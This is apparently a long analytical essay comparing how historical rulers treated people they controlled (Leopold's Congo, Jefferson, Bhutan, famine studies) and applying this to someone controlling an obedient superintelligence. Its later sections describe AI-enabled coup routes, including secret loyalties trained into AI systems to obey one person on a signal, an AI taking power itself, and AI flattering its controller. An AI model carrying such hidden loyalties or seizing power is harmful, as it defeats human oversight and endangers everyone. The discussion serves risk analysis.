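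### What Leopold promised

In September 1876 King Leopold II of Belgium invited explorers and geographers from across Europe to his palace in Brussels. He told them that opening Central Africa to civilisation was "a crusade worthy of this century of progress", proposed stations that would help end the slave trade, and denied having any selfish motive. In 1885 the European powers meeting in Berlin signed an act that bound the governments of the region to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and care for their welfare. Leopold signed the Belgian law approving it, the *Loi approuvant l'acte général de la conférence de Berlin*.

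Leopold had a lot to gain from these promises. Vandersmissen (2011) describes in *The king's most eloquent campaigner* how most Belgian politicians thought colonies expensive and feared that one would endanger the country's neutrality, so he looked for support elsewhere. He flattered scholars, journalists and diplomats into helping him, and dropped them when they became useless or disobedient. Geographical societies spread his humanitarian arguments.

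Leopold may have believed some of what he said, but he evidently wanted a colony before he had a humanitarian reason for one. He had been studying possible colonies since the early 1860s, and he turned his attention from East Asia to Central Africa only in 1875.

### A king with a parliament

In Belgium, Leopold had more power than most constitutional monarchs. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) reports that he twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked and complained openly that the constitution constrained him. He also supported workers' right to strike, a large programme of public works, and an 1889 law that kept children under 12 out of work and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita considers him a fine leader of Belgium.

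This probably gives Leopold too much credit for Belgium's reforms. When he came to the throne, only 137,000 people could vote in a country of nearly six million. The reforms of the late 1880s followed strikes and riots in which soldiers shot workers, and parliament gave all men the vote in 1893 during a general strike. But if Leopold helped his Belgian subjects partly because they could cause him trouble, that supports Bueno de Mesquita's main point that Belgium and the Congo gave him very different incentives.

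### Rubber

At first, the Congo Free State's officials seized ivory and made villages supply food and porters, but this didn't bring in enough to pay for conquering and running the territory. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared almost all the land, and everything that grew on it, to be state property. Lowes and Montero point out in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* that this went against the spirit of the Berlin agreement, which had promised free trade. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had just raised the demand for rubber, and the forests were full of wild rubber vines. Leopold leased large areas to private companies, and the state kept a financial interest in some of them.

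*Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) describes how the state collected rubber as a tax that people owed in labour. In the territory of Abir, one of the largest companies, an agent listed the men in each village and required four kilograms of dry rubber from each every two weeks. Armed sentries, who lived in the village at its expense, flogged, imprisoned or shot those who fell behind. When a whole village fell behind, soldiers took hostages, burned crops or massacred people. The agents' pay depended on how much rubber they delivered, so they gained from cruelty if it produced more.

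Some people resisted by cutting down the vines. Roes quotes a district commissioner who told a subordinate to warn one community that if they cut another vine, he would "exterminate them to the last man".

Edmund Morel, a British shipping clerk, noticed that ships from the Congo brought valuable cargoes to Belgium and carried back little except weapons. He concluded that Leopold was using forced labour and began campaigning against it. In 1903 the British government sent its consul, Roger Casement, up the river to investigate. In *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement* (1904), Casement estimated that the Lukolela district had held 5,000 people when he visited in 1887, and he found fewer than 600 there on his return. He met a boy of 11 or 12 whose right hand had been cut off at the wrist during an expedition of government soldiers with white officers. A company sentry said he was holding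 eleven women until their husbands brought in enough rubber.

In November 1903 Leopold's government limited forced labour to 40 hours a month. Roes reports that officials in Brussels also made clear that the rules should regularise existing practice and that revenue should keep rising. Leopold then appointed a commission of inquiry. Arthur Conan Doyle's campaigning book *The Crime of the Congo* quotes the commission's finding that rubber collectors could spend barely two or three days in their villages before the next demand, which the commission called a flagrant breach of the government's own 40-hour law.

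### How many people died

Bueno de Mesquita writes that Leopold's regime may have killed as many as ten million people. Lowes and Montero, citing the historians Adam Hochschild and Jan Vansina, give the same number as an estimate of all deaths between 1880 and 1920, or about half the population. That period begins before Leopold's rule and ends after it. Much of the population decline came from sleeping sickness, smallpox, hunger and a falling birth rate.

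Nobody counted the population in 1885, so every estimate of the decline depends on a guess about how many people there were then. The fact-checking site Lenz quotes the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson's estimate that the population fell from between 10.5 and 15 million in 1885 to about 10 million in the 1920s, a loss of half a million to five million people.

Roes thinks a firm death toll is impossible to establish, but he rejects the idea that epidemics had little to do with Leopold's regime. Diseases spread along the state's transport routes, and forced labour left people exhausted and malnourished. So violence alone probably killed far fewer than ten million people, but the regime could still have contributed to millions of deaths.

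### Other explanations for the difference

Belgium and the Congo Free State differed in more than the constraints on Leopold. His Congolese subjects were African, lived thousands of kilometres away, and had rubber on their land.

Many Europeans of Leopold's class believed that Africans were an inferior race. Bueno de Mesquita tests whether racism explains Leopold's cruelty by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese himself and ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu also enriched himself and his supporters while most people stayed poor, and his government tortured and killed opponents. This is good evidence that plunder doesn't require racism. But Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions, so racism may well have made Leopold worse. Mobutu also had less reason to force people to work, because his money came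 from copper and foreign aid.

Africans could not vote any European ruler out of office, so the closest available comparison is with neighbouring colonies under different governments. According to The New York Review of Books, French, German and Portuguese officials copied Leopold's hostage system in their own territories, with equally catastrophic results. France was a republic with an elected parliament, but the people collecting rubber in its colonies had no vote. Accountability seems to protect people who can hold a ruler to account much more than it protects others under his rule.

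Leopold never visited the Congo, and that distance made the cruelty there easier to ignore. But he can't have been unaware of it after Casement's report became public in 1904, and he held on to the territory for another four years.

Money explains the timing better. The rubber system began in one district in 1893 and spread as demand rose. In the formula from the first section, the gain *G* from forcing people to work had suddenly become very large, while the other side of the formula had not changed. But a need for money doesn't explain why the system continued, because by about 1900 the state had large surpluses. Roes notes that Leopold spent much of the money on imperial projects and self-aggrandisement instead of on governing the Congo properly.

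Leopold also ruled through other people. Roes criticises historians for concentrating on the king's character, when the state was too weak to control its agents, who often raided for food and labour on their own initiative. The state's African allies had their own aims, and slave-raiding had already made much of the region violent. So Leopold didn't order most of the killings, but he constantly pressed his subordinates to deliver more and presided over a bonus system that rewarded them for it. Someone who wanted the rubber but cared about the collectors could have tied the agents' pay not only to how much they delivered, but to something else as well.

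### After 1908

International pressure and criticism at home led the Belgian parliament to take the Congo away from Leopold in 1908. Van Oost and Henriet, in *After Red Rubber*, found that the violence did not fall quickly afterward, which suggests that his unchecked authority was not its only cause. In April 1910 a district commissioner led an expedition against villages that refused to collect rubber, massacring a reported 167 men, women and children. Three days after the expedition ended, Belgium's new king, Albert, gave a speech contrasting Belgian rule with the old way of exploiting a country to excess.

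Many of Leopold's officials kept their jobs, and the new government went on leasing land to companies. The Congolese still had no say in who ruled them. The worst abuses gradually became rarer, but the rubber vines were also running out, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from parliament's control.

Some of the damage persists today. Lowes and Montero compared people living just inside the old borders of two rubber concessions with people living just outside. The borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely mapped, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those inside have less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs are 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, probably because the companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not cooperate and made their successors' families into ruling lineages.

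### Jefferson at Monticello

Leopold may never have meant his promises. Thomas Jefferson, the main author of the Declaration of Independence, is a better example of someone with sincere ideals and private power over others. He owned more than 600 people over his lifetime, mostly at Monticello, his Virginia plantation. Outsiders rarely interfered with how owners treated the people they enslaved.

In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), Jefferson described slavery as "the most unremitting despotism" on one side and degrading submission on the other. He thought a man would have to be a prodigy to keep his morals in such a position. In 1784 he proposed banning slavery from the western territories, and Congress rejected the ban by a single vote.

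At home Jefferson behaved differently. He wrote that whipping the boys who worked in his nail factory would degrade them in their own eyes. But a year after one of his overseers beat a sick teenager so badly that the boy could not lift his hand to his head, Jefferson wrote that he could never find a man who suited his purposes better than that overseer. In 1812 he told a correspondent that he had ordered Jame Hubbard, a recaptured runaway, severely flogged in front of his old companions. In 1820 he remarked that a woman who bore a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. Most historians now think that he fathered six children with Sally Hemings, whom he owned and who could not legally refuse him.

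Jefferson freed two enslaved people during his life and five more in his will. He died in 1826, and six months later his heirs auctioned about 130 others to pay his debts.

Those debts were an external constraint, as was an 1806 Virginia law that made newly freed people leave the state within a year. They don't fully excuse him, because other Virginians freed people under the same laws. Robert Carter, a rich planter, began freeing more than 450 people in 1791. In 1814 Edward Coles, a younger neighbour, asked Jefferson to speak out for emancipation. Jefferson replied that freeing people raised in slavery was like abandoning children, and advised Coles to keep his slaves and treat them well. Five years later Coles took his 17 slaves to Illinois, freed them and gave land to the families.

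Jefferson's reply works like the rigged coin in the experiments on moral hypocrisy, because it let him keep his slaves and still think of himself as their protector. He may have believed it, and he was more critical of slavery than most slave owners.

Carter and Coles were also unusual, because most owners who could have given up this power kept it. Virginia had let owners free people without special permission since 1782, but the 1800 census counted about 20,000 free Black people in the state and about 346,000 enslaved people. Owners would have lost a great deal of money by freeing people, and their neighbours rarely expected them to do it.

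### Rulers who gave up power

In March 1783 unpaid officers of the American army were considering defying Congress. George Washington, their commander, talked them out of it, and in December he handed his command back to Congress and went home. In 1796 he announced that he would not seek a third term as president, and he left office the following March. Electors had chosen him unanimously both times, and no law limited how long he could serve.

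Washington never had unchecked authority. His army was short of money and eager to go home, and the states had their own militias. He also cared deeply about his reputation, which rose enormously when he resigned. But other successful generals, such as Oliver Cromwell and Napoleon, took power in partly similar circumstances, so Washington's values probably mattered as well.

George Washington gave up the presidency willingly, but he was slower to give up his power over the people he enslaved. In 1796, the year he announced his retirement, Ona Judge escaped from enslavement in his household, and he spent years trying to get her back. His will directed that the 123 people he owned outright be freed, but only after his wife's death.

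Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, had much more power to give up. He came to the throne in 1972, at 16. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to a council of ministers and pressed the national assembly to accept the right to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. Many of its members asked him not to. He then had a constitution drafted, and abdicated in 2006, at 51. Bhutan held its first parliamentary elections in 2007 and 2008, and its constitution requires kings to retire at 65.

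This case is a strong counterexample to Glaucon's claim that nobody would use such power justly. The king faced no serious revolt, and his subjects mostly wanted him to stay. He had also inherited the throne, rather than winning it through the kind of struggle that tends to select ruthless people.

However, his government treated one group of his subjects very differently. In the early 1990s around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people from the south, perhaps a sixth of the population, ended up in refugee camps in Nepal. They had lost their citizenship under new laws or fled from soldiers and police. The government maintained that most were illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily. The king's concern for the people he saw as his own was probably real, but it did not extend to everyone he ruled. This resembles the difference between benevolence and universalism in Schwartz's surveys.

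Few rulers follow the king's example. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that about two-thirds happened because rulers trying to keep power made mistakes, such as calling an election they expected to win. Many of the other rulers chose democracy because they were already under pressure.

### Evidence from many rulers

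Studying many rulers reduces the risk of picking convenient examples. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Growth changed after the deaths of autocrats, but there was no clear change after the deaths of democratic leaders. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislatures limited the ruler. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make an economy about 16 per cent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been.

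The study suggests that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can overrule him. A country under such a ruler might do better or worse than it otherwise would, and its people can't easily correct a bad result. Economic growth is a poor measure of a ruler's kindness, though, and the study doesn't show whether autocrats are worse than democrats on average.

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He attributed 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian states, 29 million to other authoritarian states and 2 million to democracies. Historians regard some of his totals as much too high, especially his 62 million for the Soviet Union. He also counted few colonial deaths at first and later raised that figure sharply. But the gap between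 dictatorships and democracies is too wide for such errors to close, at least in how governments treated their own citizens.

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997 to find what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or political mass murder. With other factors held equal, the odds were about three and a half times higher in autocracies than in democracies. For example, if the chance were 10 per cent in a democracy, it would be 28 per cent in an otherwise similar autocracy. Harff also found that ideology was a separate cause, as killings were more likely when the rulers' beliefs marked some group as having no place in society.

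Autocracies also differ from democracies in wealth and history, and no study can adjust for every difference. Harff's cases all began with an upheaval, so they show how rulers behave under threat, not how an autocrat would behave if nothing could threaten him.

### The constraints that autocrats still faced

Every ruler in these studies needed other people's help, so none was completely unconstrained. Bueno de Mesquita's account of Leopold comes from what he and his colleagues call selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in office. According to the theory, leaders with a small winning coalition buy its loyalty with private rewards, while leaders with a large one have to provide things that benefit everyone.

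Suppose a ruler has revenue of $100 million a year. If he needs the loyalty of 100 officers who each want $100,000, he pays them $10 million and can do what he likes with the other $90 million. If he needs a million supporters, splitting the whole budget among them would give each only $100. He would do better to spend it on roads and clean water, which might be worth $300 to each.

Rulers therefore have more incentive to govern decently when they need many supporters, and more incentive to plunder when they need only a few. But the first ruler could spend his $90 million on his people if he cared about them. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, have done so. He thinks most have had no sense of civic duty, and that many of the rest, such as Mao Zedong, had disastrous ideas about how to help. If he is right, needing few supporters explains only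 some of the harm, and the rest comes from the rulers' own values or judgement.

Scarcity mostly made rulers harsher, because they had to take whatever they wanted for armies, palaces or supporters from their subjects. Some writers on AI therefore expect a controller with almost unlimited wealth to be kinder. History only partly supports this, because wealth reduces a ruler's need to please people as well as the need to exploit them. Mobutu had copper and billions of dollars in aid, and he stole much of it. Bueno de Mesquita argues that rulers with rich natural resources are especially likely to narrow the group they depend on, because they can pay for their own protection without their subjects' cooperation.

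Fear of losing power also made some rulers harsher and others kinder. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them. Dictators who purged possible rivals therefore often faced a real threat. Fear of the public can make a ruler kinder, as it seems to have done for Leopold in Belgium, or it can lead him to shoot protesters. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would lose the reason for both purges and concessions.

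### Famine and bad information

Rulers have also had to rely on subordinates who were afraid to bring them bad news. In 1958 Mao's government launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and collectivise its farming. Local officials competed to report huge harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was nearer 200 million. It then took grain from villages based on the false reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign. Most estimates of deaths from the resulting famine are between 15 and 45 million.

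Mao had not set out to starve the peasants, so better information might have saved many lives. But he had chosen to make it dangerous to tell him what was happening. The leadership's ignorance sometimes protected people too, since villagers who hid grain from the collectors were more likely to survive.

The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. In his account, a free press alerts the government to hunger early, and a government that has to win elections has a strong reason to respond. A famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, when Britain ruled India, but India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, despite severe droughts.

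In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection*, Olivier Rubin (2009) questions how reliable this protection is. He examined food crises under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, and argued that democratic politics did not guarantee a good response and sometimes hindered one. These crises killed far fewer people than China's famine, so they weaken Sen's absolute claim more than his comparison. Many autocracies have also avoided famine, and better transport and foreign aid have made famine rarer everywhere.

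Sen himself pointed out that accountability has limits. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that the gap between India's ordinary death rate and China's lower one caused about as many extra deaths in India every eight years as China's whole famine. China's rulers had done more to provide basic health care and food in normal years, though nobody could vote them out. Elections and newspapers seem to put more pressure on a government over a sudden disaster than over the poverty that kills people every year.

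## Would a person who controlled a superintelligence act on the values people profess?

Every ruler in the previous section depended on soldiers, officials or taxpayers, who could sometimes refuse, rebel or run away. Someone who could give orders to a superintelligence might need none of them. Nobody has been in that position, so predictions rest on psychology, the history of weaker rulers and simple arithmetic.

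Most of the predictions assume that a superintelligence would do what its controller wanted. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) that intelligence and obedience are independent, so a system could carry out plans of any complexity with no goal except to follow its instructions. He expects researchers to build such systems, which would not need to love humanity or be designed to refuse harmful orders.

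### Ways to gain control

According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to seize power with advanced AI are the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they could do it even in an established democracy. They might staff an army or a ministry with AI systems loyal only to them. They might build a secret loyalty into a system that appeared to serve everyone, for example by training it to obey one engineer when she gave a certain signal. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan against rivals without comparable ones.

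A controller might not need a coup. A government could lawfully own the only superintelligence, or a company owner could become so rich from one that nobody could effectively oppose them. The selection effect would probably be weaker in those cases.

Someone who used AI to seize power might also be wrong to think they were in control. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that such a person would have to trust the AI to carry out the takeover and could not easily use people to check it. If the AI had goals of its own, the person would have made it much easier for the AI to take power itself.

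If the system did obey, the controller would escape constraints that have limited even the worst rulers. *AI-enabled coups* explains that dictators still rely on other people to stay in power, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. Barak particularly worries about losing the occasional disobedient employee. His examples include Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American mass surveillance, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. Barak doubts that a government would willingly deploy an AI that might do what either man did.

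Of the terms in the first section's formula, only the controller's own gain, concern for others and self-image would be sure to count, unless the AI's makers had built in limits. Barak suggests that AI systems in government should put the constitution and other laws ahead of the orders they receive. A person in charge of such a system would not fully control it.

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should stay in charge. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken up for human control. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reported that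 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he wanted to surrender human free will absurd. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

Human control of a superintelligence could mean control by one person. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would keep a human in charge but would not meet Amodei's condition about democratic processes.

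### The case for trusting secure power

In 2026 two writers on AI safety, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated how risky it would be if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few. Herd had worked in cognitive neuroscience before turning to AI. They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds over a month, each revising their own statements, and published the results while still disagreeing. Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence, or that it act on human morality instead of one person's orders.

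Herd calls people basically good if they wish others well more than they wish them harm. He thinks this describes the vast majority of people, including most psychopaths. He accepts that powerful people are probably somewhat worse than average, but he expects secure power to make them better.

Herd believes that past rulers were cruel mainly for reasons that a person in secure control of a superintelligence would not have. They faced rivals, and many risked torture or death for themselves and their families if they lost power. They wanted wealth that they could get only from other people's land or labour. They also made terrible mistakes because subordinates misled them. One Soviet official promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A person with a loyal superintelligence would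 be safe and rich, and could learn the truth by asking it.

Herd argues that people behave better when they are safe and that their characters gradually change to match. Someone who controlled a superintelligence might have decades or centuries to reflect, and when critics called them a tyrant, they could ask an honest adviser whether the critics were right. Most people would rather be a hero than a villain if being a hero took no more effort. Herd expects most controllers to end up letting others live largely as they wish, while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects.

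Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 per cent. These are personal estimates, and he says his uncertainty is large.

Some of Herd's historical evidence is thin. One of his main examples is Russian serfdom. He concludes that nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money and seldom out of sadism, but he says he knows about the period only from asking AI models. His explanation could still be right, but a noble who ruined his serfs for money must have cared little about their welfare. Wealth and safety would remove the noble's reason for exploiting them without making him care about them more, so Herd's claim that secure power improves character needs separate evidence.

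### The case against it

cousin_it argues that people have usually suffered more when their rulers had more power over them, and cites the contrast between Leopold's treatment of the Belgians and of the Congolese. Herd replies that a controller would not need anyone's labour. cousin_it answers that this is no protection, since the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either. Herd attributes that case to greed for land, which a controller with abundant resources would have less reason to feel.

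Even if the controller can easily spare land and wealth for whatever creatures they like best, cousin_it sees no reason to assume that these would be the people alive today. The controller could design new beings, or keep some people and discard the rest.

A kind controller might also force a creed on everyone. cousin_it gives the examples of therapy meant to change gay people's sexual orientation and the Soviet project of creating a "New Soviet Man". People who rate benevolence equally highly can disagree about which acts are kind, so a high rating does not protect against this.

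One reader of the debate suggested that good rulers would never torture anyone but would offer bad people "incentives" to improve, and if the incentives made their lives hell, would say those people had chosen it freely. Herd answered that the incentives could consist entirely of extra enjoyment for better behaviour, though he doubted whether anyone should design incentives to change people. The reader replied that Herd was already restating a demand in a form that sounded acceptable.

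cousin_it also doubts that a controller would want an honest adviser. Rulers like people who agree with them, and would want the same from an AI. With nobody to contradict them, a controller might come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd thinks a controller would have to ask for flattery explicitly, and would remember having asked. But he concedes that leaders tend to attract flatterers and to avoid people who raise painful questions, which could lead them to tell their AI to flatter them.

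cousin_it expects that if several controllers competed, the winners would be those who spent least on ordinary people. Herd also considers rivalry dangerous and concludes that one controller would be safer than several. He thinks it would be even worse to give everyone an AI that could invent new weapons. cousin_it disagrees because defences would improve too. For instance, someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement. Evidence about human values can't settle whether defences would keep up with every new weapon.

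### Comfort and time

Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often make moral progress because something is wrong in their lives, and they usually try entertainment before the hard work of improving themselves. A superintelligence could provide better entertainment than anyone has ever had. The commenter compared its controller to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty he did not request, which would make it hard to predict what kind of adult he would become.

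Herd's optimism depends partly on how long a controller would have to change. The same commenter described Herd's controller as having a small chance each day of asking for the kind of guidance that leads to a good future. Given enough days, the controller would almost certainly ask, but might first do something irreversible, such as having the AI remove their capacity for doubt.

Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the controller seeks honest guidance and follows it, and a 2 per cent chance that they do something that permanently rules this out. The chance that the guidance comes first is 1/(1 + 2), or about 33 per cent, even if the reign lasts for a million years. If the AI always warned the controller before an irreversible step, and this cut the 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance would rise to about 91 per cent. So preventing permanent mistakes would help much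 more than a long reign.

A third commenter said that many people who are safe still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might try to control culture to protect their image. Herd agreed that this worry would remain but considered it much milder than the fear of torture. He argued that the simplest way to win approval would be to give people what they want. He added that a controller could instead have the AI force everyone to admire them, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. Most people would probably consider it a serious harm for someone else to rewrite their opinions.

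### The experiments that come closest

Bendahan and colleagues' leadership game is probably the experiment most like the controller's situation, since the leaders were anonymous, had no rivals and faced no objections from their followers. Power made even leaders with high honesty scores more selfish, which counts against the idea that security alone improves people. However, the leaders had only 15 rounds in which to change, and they could gain extra money only by taking it from followers, whereas a controller could become richer without taking anything from anyone.

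The experiments on avoiding information test Herd's assumption that a controller would ask for the truth. Many people did not ask, but far fewer stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose not to know. A superintelligence that described the victims of every order by default would therefore probably restrain its controller more than one that waited for questions. However, cousin_it expects rulers to reject that kind of adviser.

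The most encouraging results for Herd come from the lost wallets and the $10,000 gifts, where decency took little sacrifice. Like a controller, the participants had little to fear. But the wallets clearly belonged to someone else, while a controller might come to believe that everything was theirs. The recipients of the $10,000 also had no power over anyone.

The historical evidence for cousin_it's view involves real power and real victims, but the rulers needed labour or feared being overthrown, and Herd says those constraints would change. The looters in police strikes had only a few days of impunity and no authority. Milgram's volunteers were following orders, so they are a better model for an obedient AI than for the person controlling it. But many of them stopped before the maximum shock, which a fully obedient system would never do.

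### Cheap generosity

Herd's argument does not require the controller to be very kind, because a superintelligence might produce so much that even someone who cared very little about others could make them rich without noticing the loss.

Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose a controller divides total resources *R* between their own use, *c*, and everyone else, *g*. They choose the split that maximises

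ln(c) + w·ln(g), where c + g = R

At the best split, moving a little from one side to the other brings no gain. This happens when 1/c = w/g, so g = wc. Since c + g = R, it follows that

g = wR / (1 + w)

The weight *w*, which applied to single dollars in the first section, now applies to proportional gains. A person with a *w* of 0.01 gives away about 1 per cent of their resources, whether they are rich or poor. If *R* is 1,000 times what the world produces today, everyone else together gets 9.9 times today's output. That would raise their average income from roughly $14,000 a year to nearly $140,000, and the controller would still keep 99 per cent of the total.

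| Weight on others (*w*) | Total is 10 times today's output | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The table gives what everyone else would receive, as a multiple of today's output. With a weight of 0.01, the world would have to become about 100 times richer before other people were as well off as they are now. If the controller took over when output was ten times today's, the same weight would leave everyone else with a tenth of what they have now. So the early years could be terrible even if the calculation is right.

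Under the formula, people also give away the same share at every level of wealth. But people promised charity a smaller share of larger lottery prizes, and if the share kept falling as wealth grew, the controller would leave others less than shown in the table.

Rivalry would weaken the argument much further. Someone in an arms race may want each additional factory as much as the one before. We can model this by replacing ln(c) with c, measured in multiples of today's output, and the best choice becomes g = w. With a weight of 0.01, everyone else would get 1 per cent of today's output, even if the total were a million times larger. cousin_it similarly argues that competition can use up any amount of resources. Herd replies that a period of intense competition would probably be brief, and that spending 1 per cent of a rapidly growing total on ordinary people would still make them richer than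 ever.

A taste for status has a similar effect. Suppose the controller also enjoys being richer than others, which adds s·ln(c/g) to the formula. The best choice is then

g = (w − s)R / (1 + w)

If *R* is 1,000 and *w* is 0.01, everyone else receives about five times today's output when *s* is 0.005 and about as much as today when *s* is 0.009. If *s* is 0.01 or more, they receive nothing, because the pleasure of being ahead cancels all the concern for others. So a preference for superiority that would hardly show in ordinary life could determine whether everyone else receives several times today's output or nothing.

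Ill will means that the weight *w* is negative, so the controller would give up resources to make others worse off. They might feel ill will towards only one group. A large weight on most people would not protect that group, just as the king of Bhutan's concern for most of his subjects did not protect the Nepali-speaking ones.

*g* measures how much people receive, not what the controller makes them do. *Alignment to Evil* describes an authoritarian who wants worship but does not want to decide what people do each day. Such a ruler could have everything they wanted while other people had most of what they wanted. The demands of a ruler who wanted everybody to share their religion or raise children in a particular way would conflict with other people's wishes far more often, and extra wealth would not resolve the conflict.

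### One draw

These arguments concern a typical person, but the controller would be one particular person. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent, in the sense that they enjoy harming others, and that malevolent people are ten times likelier than others to gain control. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are malevolent and 9,900 are not. For every chance that an ordinary person has, a malevolent person has ten, so the probability that the controller is malevolent is

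(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) = 1,000 / 10,900 ≈ 9%

This is near the top of Herd's range for a truly horrible outcome. Both inputs are guesses. Herd thinks that people who are sadistic towards most others make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, perhaps much less, though he agrees they are more common in positions of power. Workplace research suggests an advantage much smaller than tenfold, since psychopathic traits correlate only weakly with becoming a leader. The chance of a malevolent person gaining control would be 2 per cent if such people were twice as likely as others to gain it, and about 50 per cent if a violent struggle made them a hundred times likelier.

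A high average rating of kindness in surveys does little to reduce the risk that the person in control is malevolent. When a country votes on its policies, a malevolent 1 per cent of the population usually loses, but no majority can outvote a person who decides everything.

Herd therefore thinks that a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person. If five people share control and decide by majority, and each has an independent 9 per cent chance of being malevolent, the chance that at least three are malevolent is about 0.6 per cent. But people who seize power together usually choose one another, so their characters are unlikely to be independent, and the most ruthless member may remove the others.

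Sharing control of one AI is also very different from giving each person their own. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 38 per cent chance that at least one of the five is malevolent, and that person could use their AI without anyone else's agreement. This is part of Herd's case against spreading such AI widely. How much harm a malevolent person could do depends on which side is right in the dispute about weapons and defences.

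Keeping malevolent people out of control would not guarantee a good outcome. The other 91 per cent would include people who care very little about others, people who care only about their own nation, and people with sincere beliefs about how everyone should live.

### Takeover by a human or by an AI

In a January 2025 article that Forethought later republished, Tom Davidson argued that a person who took over the world might be worse than an AI that did. He expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution favoured selfishness when people could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it. Developers can reward AI systems for being kind and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than parents or neighbours can monitor a person.

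However, the average person and the average AI would not take over the world, so the relevant comparison is between a person who would and an AI that would. Davidson is less certain about the values of future AI systems than about those of humans, which means the worst AI systems might be worse than the worst people.

Suppose moral character follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 among AI systems. If only those who scored below −1.5 would seize power, about 7 per cent of people and 11 per cent of AI systems would do so, with average scores of about −1.9 and −2.5 respectively. The AI systems that seized power would be worse than the people who did, even though AI systems would be better on average.

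Davidson thinks a cut-off like this is misleading. In his view, whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on whether its developers have taught it to accept human control, and less on how good its other goals are, so it might want good things for people and still take over. In the example, if takeover were unrelated to moral character, the AI systems that took over would still average 1. Davidson expects selection to be harsher among humans, because the people most likely to take over are self-obsessed and manipulative. Humans may also act out of sadism or revenge, which developers would try not to encourage in an AI.

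Davidson acknowledges an argument on the other side, similar to Herd's, that people with these traits often treat others badly to get something, and a world ruler with advanced technology would have less reason to do so. He also warns that developers may increasingly train future systems to complete tasks, which could teach them to be productive but not kind. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

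Readers of the article that Forethought republished disputed this. Some argued that it holds only if training AI systems to have good goals is fairly easy. Systems often learn something other than what their trainers intended, such as recognising rulers in medical photographs instead of tumours. One reader added that hardly any competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with strange goals might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

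Another reader answered that nobody can know what humans would do with such power, because no one has ever had it. Hitler needed the cooperation of the people around him. If he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed far more people.

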